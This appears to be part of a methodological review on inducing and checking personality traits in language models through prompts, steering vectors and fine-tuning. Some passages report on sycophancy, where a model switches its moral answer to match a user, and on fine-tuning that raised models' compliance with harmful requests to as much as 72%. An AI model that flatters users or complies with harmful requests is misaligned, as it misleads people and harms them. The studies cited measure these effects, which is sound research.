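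v ≈ (difference in average agreeableness) × a + (difference in share of long replies) × b

With the shares of long replies from the Sydney experiment (80% and 20%), v would contain 0.6b, however many replies went into the averages.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sets of prompts used to build a steering vector often differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing, so the vector may encode any of these instead of the concept. Their own vectors mostly steer between word meanings, such as from "treasury" to "bank". To build them, they gave the model two lists of clues and discarded pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens or in which a clue gave the answer away. In total, their filters reduced 500 candidate pairs to about 130.

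A vector can appear to work perfectly on the task it came from and still be contaminated. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show this with logic problems instead of personas. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it always answered that it followed. It was therefore almost always right when the statement did follow, as "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and always wrong when the two contradicted each other, as "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice" do.

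Yuan and Vlachos then subtracted the model's average activations when it failed from its average activations when it succeeded. Applying the resulting vector only to contradictions raised accuracy on them from zero to 100%. But when they applied it to the problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. The vector had mostly captured the label rather than better reasoning, because the problems the model solved and the problems it failed had different labels.

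A transfer test applies a steering vector where the intended concept and a suspected artefact would produce different results. Persona vectors need this test. Suppose most of the agreeable replies used to build the vector begin with "yes" or "you're right". The vector might then make a model agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia simply by making "yes" more likely. The researcher could ask the steered model "Am I a burden to my friends?", where the kind answer is usually "no". If the vector makes "yes" more likely here too, it encodes the word rather than the trait.

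Contamination is easier to prevent than to remove. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels across the two sets, or swapping the labels in some examples. For agreeableness, this would mean pairing replies to the same question that have similar lengths, formats and facts, and including kind replies that say "no". For vectors that already exist, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of recognisable components, on the differences between the two sets. They found that a vector for "unsafe" replies contained components related to refusing requests, and that removing them changed the model's behaviour selectively. Because the method relies on an LLM judge to name the components, a researcher would want to repeat the transfer test afterwards.

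Refusals can also distort the contrast set. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, couldn't build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any evil replies. Partial refusal is harder to notice. If a model refuses only some of the questions, the remaining replies will come disproportionately from harmless questions, and the vector may encode the subject matter of those questions.

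### Whether trait vectors act independently

Even an uncontaminated agreeableness vector may change other traits. Researchers often check for this by measuring the cosine similarity between trait vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Adding a vector leaves the activations unchanged along any direction orthogonal to it.

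Feng and colleagues describe their ten vectors as approximately orthogonal. That seems generous, because "calm" and "dependable" had a similarity of 0.75, "outgoing" and "careless" 0.64, and "nervous" and "careless" 0.60. They tested whether the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" mattered by steering with the "nervous" vector alone. As α rose from 0 to 2, judged nervousness rose by 83.8 points and judged carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. They conclude that steering stays well targeted. But at α = 1, carelessness had risen by 7.7 points and nervousness by 32.6, or 24% as much, so the percentage depends on α.

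Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found far more interference. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B towards the high and low pole of each Big Five trait, and an LLM judge scored all five traits from 1 to 5. In Llama, the unaltered agreeableness vector separated the two poles by 3.3 points in agreeableness, but also by 2.8 in conscientiousness. The openness vector changed neuroticism more than openness.

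They then made the vectors orthogonal in several ways. The simplest takes the vectors in turn and removes from each one its overlap with those before it. For two vectors of length 1, the second becomes:

v₂' = v₂ − (v₂ · v₁)v₁

Their soft version removes only half of a large overlap. The strictest adjusts all five vectors together, so that the order doesn't matter. The table gives the high-minus-low differences in Llama when the target was agreeableness:

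| Treatment of the vectors | Agreeableness | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of large overlaps removed | 3.22 | 2.56 | 2.33 | 1.67 | −2.33 |
| Orthogonal, one at a time | 2.67 | 1.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Orthogonal, all together | 3.67 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 |

Adjusting all the trait vectors together made them orthogonal, but steering for agreeableness still changed the other traits almost as much as agreeableness itself. The angle between two vectors describes the activations only at the layer where the researcher adds a vector. Later layers combine those activations in nonlinear ways, and a single reply can express several traits at once.

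Taking the vectors one at a time made the agreeableness vector more specific but weakened its effect on agreeableness. It also reversed the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors, so that steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the damage to the order of the steps. But removing an overlap can't by itself reverse a vector, and the software routine they used can flip a vector's sign, which is probably what happened. Whatever the cause, a researcher who alters a vector needs to check again which pole it raises.

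Bhandari and colleagues warn that strict orthogonality can weaken steering. In their tables, steering weakens only slightly for most traits, but fluency drops more clearly. For the openness vector, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 at the high pole and from 3.8 to about 2.8 at the low pole.

The two papers disagree partly because their designs differ. Feng and colleagues used the unsteered model as their baseline and, for this test, measured one correlated trait. Bhandari and colleagues compared opposite extremes, and their gap of 3.67 is close to the maximum possible gap of 4. Their judge's scores may also reflect a halo effect. Still, they measured all five traits for every vector, so their results are a better guide to what an agreeableness vector might change. An experimenter shouldn't assume that 18% is typical.

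### The Assistant Axis

Many trait vectors may overlap because they all partly measure how far the model has moved from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and reviewer. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

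Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average for fully played roles. Steering slightly away from the Assistant made models more willing to adopt another identity, and steering further often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the leading direction again separated traits typical of the Assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits that developers discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

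This is a problem for the Sydney experiment because a disagreeable model is also less like the Assistant, which developers trained to be accurate. If the experiment's vector changes how often the model corrects errors, the cause might be lower agreeableness or the shift away from the Assistant. The Assistant is also typically calm and dependable, which may help explain why Feng and colleagues' vectors for those two traits were so similar.

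Researchers can subtract the vector's component along the Assistant Axis, but this may not separate the behaviours, given what happened when Bhandari and colleagues removed overlaps. Researchers can also steer towards other unusual traits, such as flippancy or gloom, until the model has moved as far along the axis as it does when steered towards disagreeableness. If steering towards these traits changes corrections just as much, disagreeableness isn't needed to explain the result. They could also build the vector from two unusual characters, such as a kind pirate and an unkind one, whose replies are about equally far from the Assistant.

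### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a trait into a model, a researcher collects example conversations that express the trait and trains the model on them. She usually updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and chooses how many examples to use, how long to train and how large each update should be. Like a steering vector, fine-tuning leaves no trait words in the prompt, but it changes the model's weights, so the trait doesn't depend on adding anything while the model runs.

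Fine-tuning can also teach the model other features that the training examples share. A set of agreeable conversations might contain longer replies, more emotional subjects and fewer corrections, and the model can learn all three. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would also mix the effect of agreeableness with the effect of any extra training. A better comparison is with a second copy of the original, trained for the same number of steps on the same conversations rewritten without the trait. The conclusions of the published experiments on warmth fine-tuning depend partly on controls of this kind.

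The choice of fine-tuning data can greatly affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), then tested them with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8% of the requests after training on sycophancy and 61% after training on hallucination. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 20% and 72%.

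They also tried preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning to reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait, and removes the vector afterwards. As they raised the strength of the hallucination vector, Qwen's compliance with harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, but its judged hallucination stayed at 77.3%. The vector therefore changed refusals much more than hallucination, the trait it targeted. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points in any of their series, so checking only general ability would have missed the change in refusals.

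### Setting the dose

Steering has to be strong enough to change the trait but weak enough that the model still writes normally. Frising and Balcells found that their model's replies turned to gibberish when the steering strength, α, was above 0.4 or below −0.4, whereas Feng and colleagues used values up to 2. These values aren't comparable, because the vectors differ in length and the researchers added them in different places. Hiramatsu and colleagues make α easier to compare by setting the length of the added vector to a chosen fraction of the average length of the activations. But the same fraction can still change one trait a lot and another hardly at all.

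Bhandari and colleagues (2025) chose the highest steering strength that kept average fluency at or above 3.5 out of 5. This rule keeps the text readable, but it sets every vector as high as the fluency threshold allows, and a model near that limit may correct fewer errors because it is barely coherent. A lower strength is safer when the experiment only needs a detectable change in agreeableness.

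Vectors can run into the same ceiling as the prompts for high agreeableness. These are judged scores out of 100 from Feng and colleagues, each for a vector that targets the trait in the first column:

| Trait | α = −1 | Unsteered | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
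| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |

Moving the compassion vector from −1 to 1 raises compassion by 24.1 points, but 19 of those points lie below the model's normal level. Vectors for opposite traits can also have very different effects. Adding the "careless" vector at full strength makes the model almost completely careless, while adding its supposed opposite, "dependable", has no effect.

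Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested 53 traits in two models and called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points at the highest steering strength. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits outside the models' normal character, including sycophancy and hyperbole. Because steering raises natural traits so little, the practical way to manipulate one in an experiment is to lower it.

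The traits that are hard to steer differ between models. Sheta found in *Not Neurotic Enough!* that neuroticism in small Llama models was hard to steer in either direction, while agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably. But Feng and colleagues raised nervousness in Qwen to 96.8, and the neuroticism vector that Bhandari and colleagues used worked well in Llama 3 8B but hardly at all in Ministral. Researchers therefore can't assume that a dose that works in one model will work in another.

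The prompt can also cancel a vector's effect completely. Frising and Balcells gave a steered model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Changing α shifted its choices from one kind to the other. But when they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model chose extraverted statements whatever the value of α. The vectors also had little visible effect on open-ended replies. A vector calibrated on a questionnaire with an empty system prompt may therefore do nothing in a customer-service bot with two pages of instructions.

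#### Comparing doses across methods

These problems make it hard to say which method is strongest, and published rankings conflict. Handa, Wu and colleagues, in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, report that fine-tuned models expressed the intended traits best but got worse at other tasks, while prompted models lost little ability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that prompts containing a few example replies beat fine-tuning on open-ended questions. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, steering scored 9.60 out of 10, fine-tuning 9.61 and the model-written descriptions 9.43. Each ranking compares particular prompts, vectors and training runs, and a stronger version of any of them could change the order.

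Researchers can compare methods more fairly by testing each at several strengths and matching them on the measured change in the trait. Suppose prompting a model to be "slightly kind" raises its judged agreeableness by 4 points and "very kind" by 10, while a steering vector raises it by 3, 6 and 10 points at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The researcher would compare "very kind" with the vector at 1.5, because both raise agreeableness by 10 points. The judge should score the model's ordinary behaviour rather than its questionnaire answers.

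Sometimes two methods can't produce the same level of a trait. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the expression of sycophancy or hallucination from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. Subtracting the steering vectors from the original models could only lower the traits from their starting levels. The two ranges didn't overlap, so the researchers couldn't compare the methods at the same trait level.

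### Choosing a method

The best method depends mostly on what the researcher wants to claim and whether she can access the model's activations or weights. With many commercial models she can access neither, so she has to use prompts.

| Method | Prefer it when | Main risk | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The claim is about models that people instruct to behave in a certain way, or the model is closed | The model acts out the wording, or the wording changes the task | A neutral prompt of the same length and form, and several paraphrases of each pole |
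| Steering vector | The experiment needs finely graded doses with no trait words in the prompt | The vector encodes an artefact, other traits or departure from the Assistant | A transfer test, and vectors for other unusual traits at a matched distance from the Assistant |
| Fine-tuning | The claim is about what training does to a model, or the trait has to last without any intervention while the model runs | The model learns other features of the examples, or refuses more or less often | A twin trained on the same conversations without the trait |

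## Checking that the intended trait changed

Whichever method a researcher chooses, she has to check whether her two versions of the model differ in agreeableness, and by how much. She can give both versions a personality questionnaire, have an LLM judge score their replies, ask people to rate them, or observe how they behave in a task separate from the outcome. The questionnaire is the easiest option, but a persona prompt can change the questionnaire score without changing much else.

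### Questionnaires

Questionnaire scores mean little unless a model answers consistently, so Serapio-García and colleagues tested this before they tried to change any traits. They gave each model the questions 1,250 times, varying the wording around each statement and adding short biographies. They then compared the scores from their two questionnaires, following the logic of Campbell and Fiske's matrix. These are some of their results:

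| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Margin over correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, before instruction training | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The target was for scores for the same trait to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by a margin of at least 0.40. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo's two scores for the same trait agreed well, but its scores for different traits were also too closely related. Among models trained to follow instructions, validity generally improved with size, so the best current models would probably pass. But many persona experiments use small open-weight models, and those need testing.

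Serapio-García and colleagues also checked the scores against 11 other psychological tests. For example, agreeableness should go with low aggression, and in the larger instruction-trained models it did. But the aggression test was another questionnaire, so this result shows that a model's descriptions of itself are consistent, which is weaker evidence of the trait than agreeable behaviour would be.

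A persona prompt easily produces such consistency. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) wrote prompts that set each Big Five trait in GPT-4o to low, medium or high, and tested all 243 combinations. They counted a trait as on target if its score fell in the third of a five-point scale that matched its setting. Of 1,215 scores, 1,122 were on target, and all 93 misses were for traits set to medium. This rule is better than requiring a significant difference because it specifies where each score should fall.

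The answers were suspiciously consistent, however. In people, the reliability of this 20-item questionnaire ranges from 0.65 to 0.77 depending on the trait. For the prompted model, it was at least 0.97 for every trait. Reliability rises when the profiles are far apart, which explains part of the difference. But the model could also produce such consistent answers by matching each statement to the adjectives in its prompt.

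*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* took keywords from the extraversion part of a questionnaire, put them in the persona prompt, and then used the same questionnaire to check the prompt. The extraverted version's perfect score of 5.00 may partly reflect this shared wording. Steered and fine-tuned models do not have this problem.

#### Why an effect of 15 standard deviations means little

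The same study reported the gap of 15.44 standard deviations between its extraverted and introverted versions, even though the prompts also moved the other four traits. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a condition. With the published figures, which are rounded:

d = (5.00 − 1.27) / √((0.00² + 0.34²) / 2) ≈ 15.5

In research on people, the spread comes from differences between individuals, so d expresses the effect relative to how much people normally vary. Here the spread comes from running one prompt on one model ten times, and the extraverted version scored the same every time. If the introverted version's standard deviation had been 0.10 instead of 0.34, d would have been about 53 with the same 3.73-point gap in extraversion. If both standard deviations had been zero, d would have been undefined. A researcher could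 therefore raise d by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is.

The raw gap of 3.73 points out of a possible 4 is easier to interpret. She could also divide it by the standard deviation among people who take the same questionnaire. If that were 0.8 points, the gap would be about 4.7 human standard deviations, which is still very large. She should also report how much the gap varies between paraphrases of the prompt, because repeated runs of one prompt won't show whether the effect depends on its wording.

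#### Order and format

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) cites evidence that a model's personality scores shift with the wording and order of the statements and with the conversation before them. If the model answers all the statements in one session, its early answers become context for the later ones, and it may just stay consistent with them. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this by presenting each statement separately and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the response options. With a closed model that doesn't reveal these probabilities, a researcher can open a fresh session for each statement and vary the response labels, for example by using letters in some sessions and numbers in others.

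Checking agreeableness also requires a balanced questionnaire, in which half the statements describe a disagreeable person, because a model told to be agreeable may agree with more statements regardless of their content. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4.0 if every statement describes an agreeable person. On the balanced questionnaire, the researcher reverses the answers to the disagreeable statements, so each of those 4s counts as a 2 and the model scores 3.0. Only the balanced questionnaire shows that the model's answers had nothing to do with agreeableness.

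### Self-reports and behaviour

Even a consistent self-report may not predict what the model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models personality questionnaires and tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

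The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. They used logistic regression to test how well each measure predicted whether a model had the persona. Across three styles of prompt, the coefficients were about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and about −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by about 55 if the coefficient is 4, but by only about 1.4 if it is 0.32.

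This doesn't prove that the persona left agreeableness unchanged. Han and colleagues compared the agreeable persona with the models' default behaviour, which is already agreeable, rather than with a disagreeable persona. A model might also become more cooperative and sympathetic without giving way on moral questions, although Shah and colleagues found a link between agreeableness and sycophancy in most of the models they tested. When a persona changes questionnaire scores but not the outcome, the researcher needs another measure of agreeable conduct to tell whether the manipulation failed or the hypothesis was wrong.

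The Big Five's breadth may explain part of the gap. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour above 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared Big Five questions with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which cover attitudes and intentions towards one specific action. For a card game that measures risk-taking, for example, one question was whether the model intended to flip cards carefully.

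In 11 models, the specific questions predicted behaviour fairly well when the task followed in the same conversation. The average correlation was 0.40, excluding the implicit bias task, where the expected relationship is reversed. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Models tended to adopt whatever policy the questions had just raised. Giving the questionnaire before measuring the outcome in the same conversation therefore adds a second manipulation.

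Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether personas would help, using 30 varied character descriptions. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. However, nine models had shown no positive link between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations, and the personas did not restore it in any of them. The personas were general characters rather than high and low versions of one trait, so a strong agreeableness prompt might still change both self-report and behaviour. But the result means that consistent answers about a persona are poor evidence that the model will act on it.

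### LLM judges

An LLM judge can score what a model writes to users instead of how it describes itself. The researchers checked their extraversion prompts this way. They had the model talk to a simulated user, then had GPT-5 label each conversation as extraverted or introverted. GPT-5 labelled 47 of 50 correctly. This is better evidence than the perfect questionnaire score because it is based on how the model behaved in a discussion.

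When a judge chooses between two labels, its accuracy shows only that the conversations differ recognisably. It might be right 47 times out of 50 whether the difference in the trait is moderate or extreme, and it may be relying on something else, such as length. A rating scale with a description of each point lets the researcher estimate the size of the difference. She should hide the persona prompts from the judge and have it rate each trait in a separate session, which should limit the halo effect. She also needs people to rate a sample of the same replies, because the judge's ratings can be consistent and still measure something other than agreeableness.

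The choice of replies to score matters as much as the choice of judge. In the Sydney experiment, the researcher should have the judge score replies to messages that contain no errors, rather than the replies about Sydney. A judge may call a reply disagreeable because it corrects the user. The version that corrects more errors would then be scored as less agreeable, and the check would confirm the hypothesis whether or not the prompts had changed agreeableness.

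Bin Tareaf kept the check and the outcome apart in a similar way. He simulated social networks of 100 agents with different Big Five profiles. An automatic scorer rated the traits each agent expressed in its public posts, and for every run he logged how far the ratings were from the traits he had assigned. The outcome was the agents' political opinions, which he measured by asking them in private.

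### Human raters

When an experiment studies how people react to a model, the manipulation has to change their impression of the model, so human ratings are the most direct check. Genç and colleagues recruited 193 people for this check, separately from the 360 in their main study. Each talked to one of the eight charity chatbots for three minutes, then said whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a wrong answer. Participants correctly identified the chatbot's attitude 88.6% of the time, its reasoning style 73.6% and its authority 59.1%.

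All three results were statistically significant overall, but the figures for individual chatbots are much less reassuring. These are the shares of participants who identified authority correctly:

| Chatbot's other traits | Authoritative version | Submissive version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic and emotional | 57% | 24% |
| Optimistic and rational | 79% | 23% |
| Pessimistic and emotional | 77% | 65% |
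| Pessimistic and rational | 96% | 58% |

For the optimistic and emotional chatbots, 57% of participants called the authoritative version authoritative. As many as 76% may have said the same of the submissive version, depending on how many were unsure. The prompts may therefore have had no effect on perceived authority here, or the opposite of the intended effect. Participants also correctly identified the pessimistic, rational chatbots as rational only 38% to 49% of the time. Genç and colleagues suggest that optimism sounds confident and pessimism sounds emotional.

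The researchers kept all eight chatbots because each manipulation worked overall and participants perceived most of the chatbots as intended. That standard seems too lenient for the authority manipulation. If authority has no effect on donations among the optimistic chatbots, the most likely explanation is that participants never noticed the difference in authority. Each condition should have to pass the check separately.

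Before recruiting anyone, the researchers also collected 800 replies from the chatbots and counted words in categories such as positive tone and certainty. Optimism correlated at 0.99 with the overall measure of tone. The submissive chatbots used "I" and "me" more, but expressions of certainty had no significant relationship with authority, which was an early warning that the authority prompts might be weak. Word counts take little effort and can reveal a weak prompt early. However, the prompts had asked for many of these kinds of words, so a good result would mostly have shown that the model followed instructions.

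Raters should also score traits the researcher didn't intend to change. In the extraversion study, participants rated the extraverted model 3.42 for warmth on a five-point scale and the introverted one 3.03. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had asked only about extraversion.

Human ratings have the same limit as an LLM judge's ratings when the claim is about the model's own behaviour. They can show that a model sounds kind in the replies people read, but not that it will act kindly when kindness requires giving something up.

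### Behaviour in a separate task

A behavioural check gives the model a choice in which the trait should matter and records what it chooses. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) includes a detailed example. To study how agents with different attitudes to risk compromise with a partner, the researchers first tested eight risk personas on agents playing alone, with 50 Llama 3.3 70B agents per persona.

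On each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations. Location x was worth x² points, so the rewards ranged from 1 to 81. Locations with higher rewards were closer to a predator, and an attack lost the agent 10 points. The agents had to learn the chance of an attack from experience. None of the personas mentioned the game.

The researchers then estimated each agent's appetite for risk, θ, from its choices. If V is the learned probability that a location is safe, its value to the agent is:

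value = V × reward^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ

At θ = 1, the agent maximises its average points. Below 1, large rewards count for less, which makes the agent cautious, and above 1 they count for more. Suppose location 3 is safe 90% of the time and location 8 is safe 40% of the time. At θ = 1 their values are 7.1 and 19.6, so the agent prefers location 8. At θ = 0.33 they are about 1.6 and 0.3, so it prefers location 3.

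Okada and colleagues kept three of the personas for the main experiment, which they called averse (average θ of 0.33), neutral (0.70) and risky (1.40). Agents without a persona averaged 0.65, so the neutral persona behaved much like the ordinary model and makes a good control. These differences in θ are much stronger evidence that the trait changed than questionnaire answers would be, because the agents had to act on their persona for 120 rounds while learning about the danger.

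The validation also shows that a persona can produce the intended trait and still be unsuitable for the experiment. Two of the eight personas told the agent to prefer safe options, and all 100 agents with those personas chose location 1 on every round. They were cautious, but agents that never move are useless for studying compromise, so the researchers rightly dropped both personas.

The wording of the researchers' replacement "averse" persona doesn't describe caution at all. It describes an agent who believes that the best choice has the highest average payoff and who intends to weigh gains and losses evenly, which would be θ = 1 on the researchers' own scale. Agents given this persona still behaved cautiously, so it would pass a check on behaviour alone. But a researcher couldn't say that the agents were cautious because they disliked risk, since they may have been bad at finding the highest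 average. The wording and the behaviour should both fit the construct.

The personas may also have differed in learning rate, which measures how strongly each outcome changed an agent's estimate of danger. The estimated rate averaged 0.94 for the averse agents and 0.45 for the risky agents, so the risky agents may have kept going forward partly because they learned less from attacks.

For the Sydney experiment, the task has to involve agreeableness but not correction. The researcher could ask the model to divide a bonus with another agent, choose whether to forgive a late delivery, or decide whether to swap a convenient meeting time for an inconvenient one. A task too close to the outcome, such as correcting arithmetic errors, becomes a second test of the hypothesis, but if the task is too remote, a failure may only mean that agreeableness doesn't affect it. Using several different tasks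 is safer, since a trait should show across situations.

### Why rank order is not enough

Researchers often report how well the order of the measured scores matches the intended order, using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. For Okada and colleagues' personas, ρ was 0.94, but that figure covers only the five personas that formed a ranked series, and two of those both had a θ of zero.

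A rank correlation measures only whether scores fall in the right order. If nine prompts meant to run from very low to very high agreeableness produce scores in that order, ρ is 1 whether the scores range from 1.0 to 5.0 or from 3.0 to 3.7. Bin Tareaf found that one model's agreeableness scores for nine configurations were in almost perfect order (ρ = 0.96), but the highest and lowest were only 0.71 points apart on a five-point questionnaire. Changing the agents' personalities had correspondingly little effect on that model's behaviour.

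Bin Tareaf originally required only that ρ reach 0.60. After seeing this model's results, he added a second rule, that the extremes must differ by at least one point on each trait he manipulated. Adding a rule after seeing the data is risky because a researcher can use it to remove inconvenient results. He discloses the change, points out that the rule uses only questionnaire scores and applies to every model, and reports the results of the two models he excluded. The exclusions limit the conclusion to models that respond to the prompts, but they don't unbalance the comparisons within the remaining models.

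Okada and colleagues' pilot is another example of how little ρ shows. They compared their personas with a set written in the style of Big Five statements. The rank correlations were close, at 0.92 and 0.88, but average θ ranged from 0.00 to 1.34 with their own wording and only from 0.07 to 0.92 with the Big Five wording. The Big Five personas were in nearly the right order, but even the boldest was slightly risk-averse on average.

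### Whether the persona lasts

A check at the start of a conversation may not apply by the time the researcher measures the outcome. Han and colleagues cite evidence that persona effects often weaken over long interactions. Suppose the agreeable and disagreeable versions differ by 2.0 points in rated conduct at turn 1, 1.2 points at turn 10 and 0.4 points at turn 20. If the user mentions Sydney at turn 20, the relevant gap is 0.4 points. The pilot result from turn 1 and an average over the whole conversation would both overstate it.

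The experiment's format can hide persona drift. Okada and colleagues made a separate call to the model for each decision, beginning with the persona, followed by the instructions and a table of past rounds. The model never saw its earlier replies as text, so it couldn't drift towards the style of a long conversation. This format is sensible for a game, but the result doesn't show that the persona would last through an hour of chat.

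A researcher can measure persistence directly by copying conversations at several points and running the behavioural check on the copies. The conversations should resemble those in the experiment, because a persona that lasts through twenty rounds of small talk may fade over the same amount of debugging. Steered and fine-tuned models need the same test because, although their manipulation doesn't recede into the earlier context, the conversation can still override it, as the character description did in Frising and Balcells' experiment.

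### A procedure with pass criteria

Here is one way to run these checks for the Sydney experiment. The one-point minimum comes from Bin Tareaf. The other thresholds are judgement calls that a researcher can change, provided she chooses them before seeing any results.

1. **Define the target.** She lists agreeable behaviours that don't involve correcting errors and writes three paraphrases of each persona prompt. The prompts shouldn't borrow wording from the questionnaires.
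2. **Give both versions two questionnaires.** She uses a fresh session for each statement, balances the direction of the statements and varies the response labels. The versions pass if they differ by at least one point out of five on both questionnaires, with every paraphrase. If she uses graded levels, ρ should also be at least 0.80.
3. **Rate ordinary replies.** An LLM judge and several people, none of whom know the condition, rate replies to messages without errors. The versions pass if both the judge and the people find a gap of at least one point out of five, and the two gaps are within half a point of each other.
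4. **Test behaviour.** She gives both versions the same 200 choices about sharing, forgiving and giving way. The versions pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above 10 percentage points.
5. **Repeat the ratings and the behavioural test at the outcome turn.** The versions have to meet the same minimums there.
6. **Apply the criteria to each condition and each model separately.** A good average can't make up for a condition that failed.

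Suppose the agreeable version makes the agreeable choice in 150 of the 200 cases and the disagreeable version in 110, a difference of 20 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval that treats the two sets of choices as independent runs from about 11 to 29 points, so the versions pass. With the same percentages but only 100 choices per version, the interval would run from about 7 to 33 points, and the researcher would need more data to pass them.

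If the checks disagree, which one counts depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about the model's own behaviour, the versions have to pass the behavioural test, regardless of their questionnaire scores. For a claim about how people react to the model, the human ratings count. A researcher whose prompts change only the questionnaire scores can revise the prompts and repeat the checks before collecting any outcome data. If she has already run the main experiment, she should keep all the data and describe the result as the effect of those prompts, without attributing it to agreeableness.

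## Checking that unrelated attributes stayed fixed

Two versions of a model that differ in how agreeably they behave may also differ in attributes that nobody meant to change. Models learn from text in which some attributes tend to occur together, so a prompt that states one attribute is also evidence about others. For example, a story about a man who bets his savings on horses is more likely to give him a loud jacket than a beige one. Given a persona prompt, a model similarly fills in attributes that the prompt doesn't state.

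Ren and colleagues checked whether this depends on particular words. They gave five open-weight models an invented trait, "DAX-7", defined only by examples such as choosing variable outcomes over stable ones. DAX-7 shifted everyday style choices about as much as the label "risk-seeking" did, while an arbitrary code had much less effect. They also put 16 example choices in the prompt. When these paired two attributes in the opposite way to the models' usual association, the shift reversed in all five models, although one reversal was small enough to be chance. The models therefore infer unstated attributes from whatever evidence the prompt contains.

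This inference causes problems in two kinds of experiment. In the Sydney experiment, the persona is the treatment, because the two versions differ in how the prompt describes the assistant. Some of the other changes that accompany the treatment may be part of the trait. In other experiments, the persona is fixed and the treatment is something else. For example, a researcher might describe a simulated customer as a 30-year-old man and show him one of two prices. Changing a price can't change a real customer's upbringing, so any change in the simulated customer's background is an error.

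### When a fixed persona receives different treatments

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated the problem with prices. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, showed it one of 40 products at a price between zero and twice the usual amount, and asked what it had paid last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price it gave. Its estimates of a competing product's price and the number of days until the product expired also rose. These attributes are related in real shops, but an experimenter who changes one price wants the others to stay fixed.

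The simulated customers also gave implausible answers about what they would buy. Gui and Toubia surveyed about 1,000 Americans on the same products, and they became less willing to buy as the price rose. As the price rose for the simulated customers, they became more willing to buy at first and then less willing, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. A very low price may have suggested that the product was close to its expiry date.

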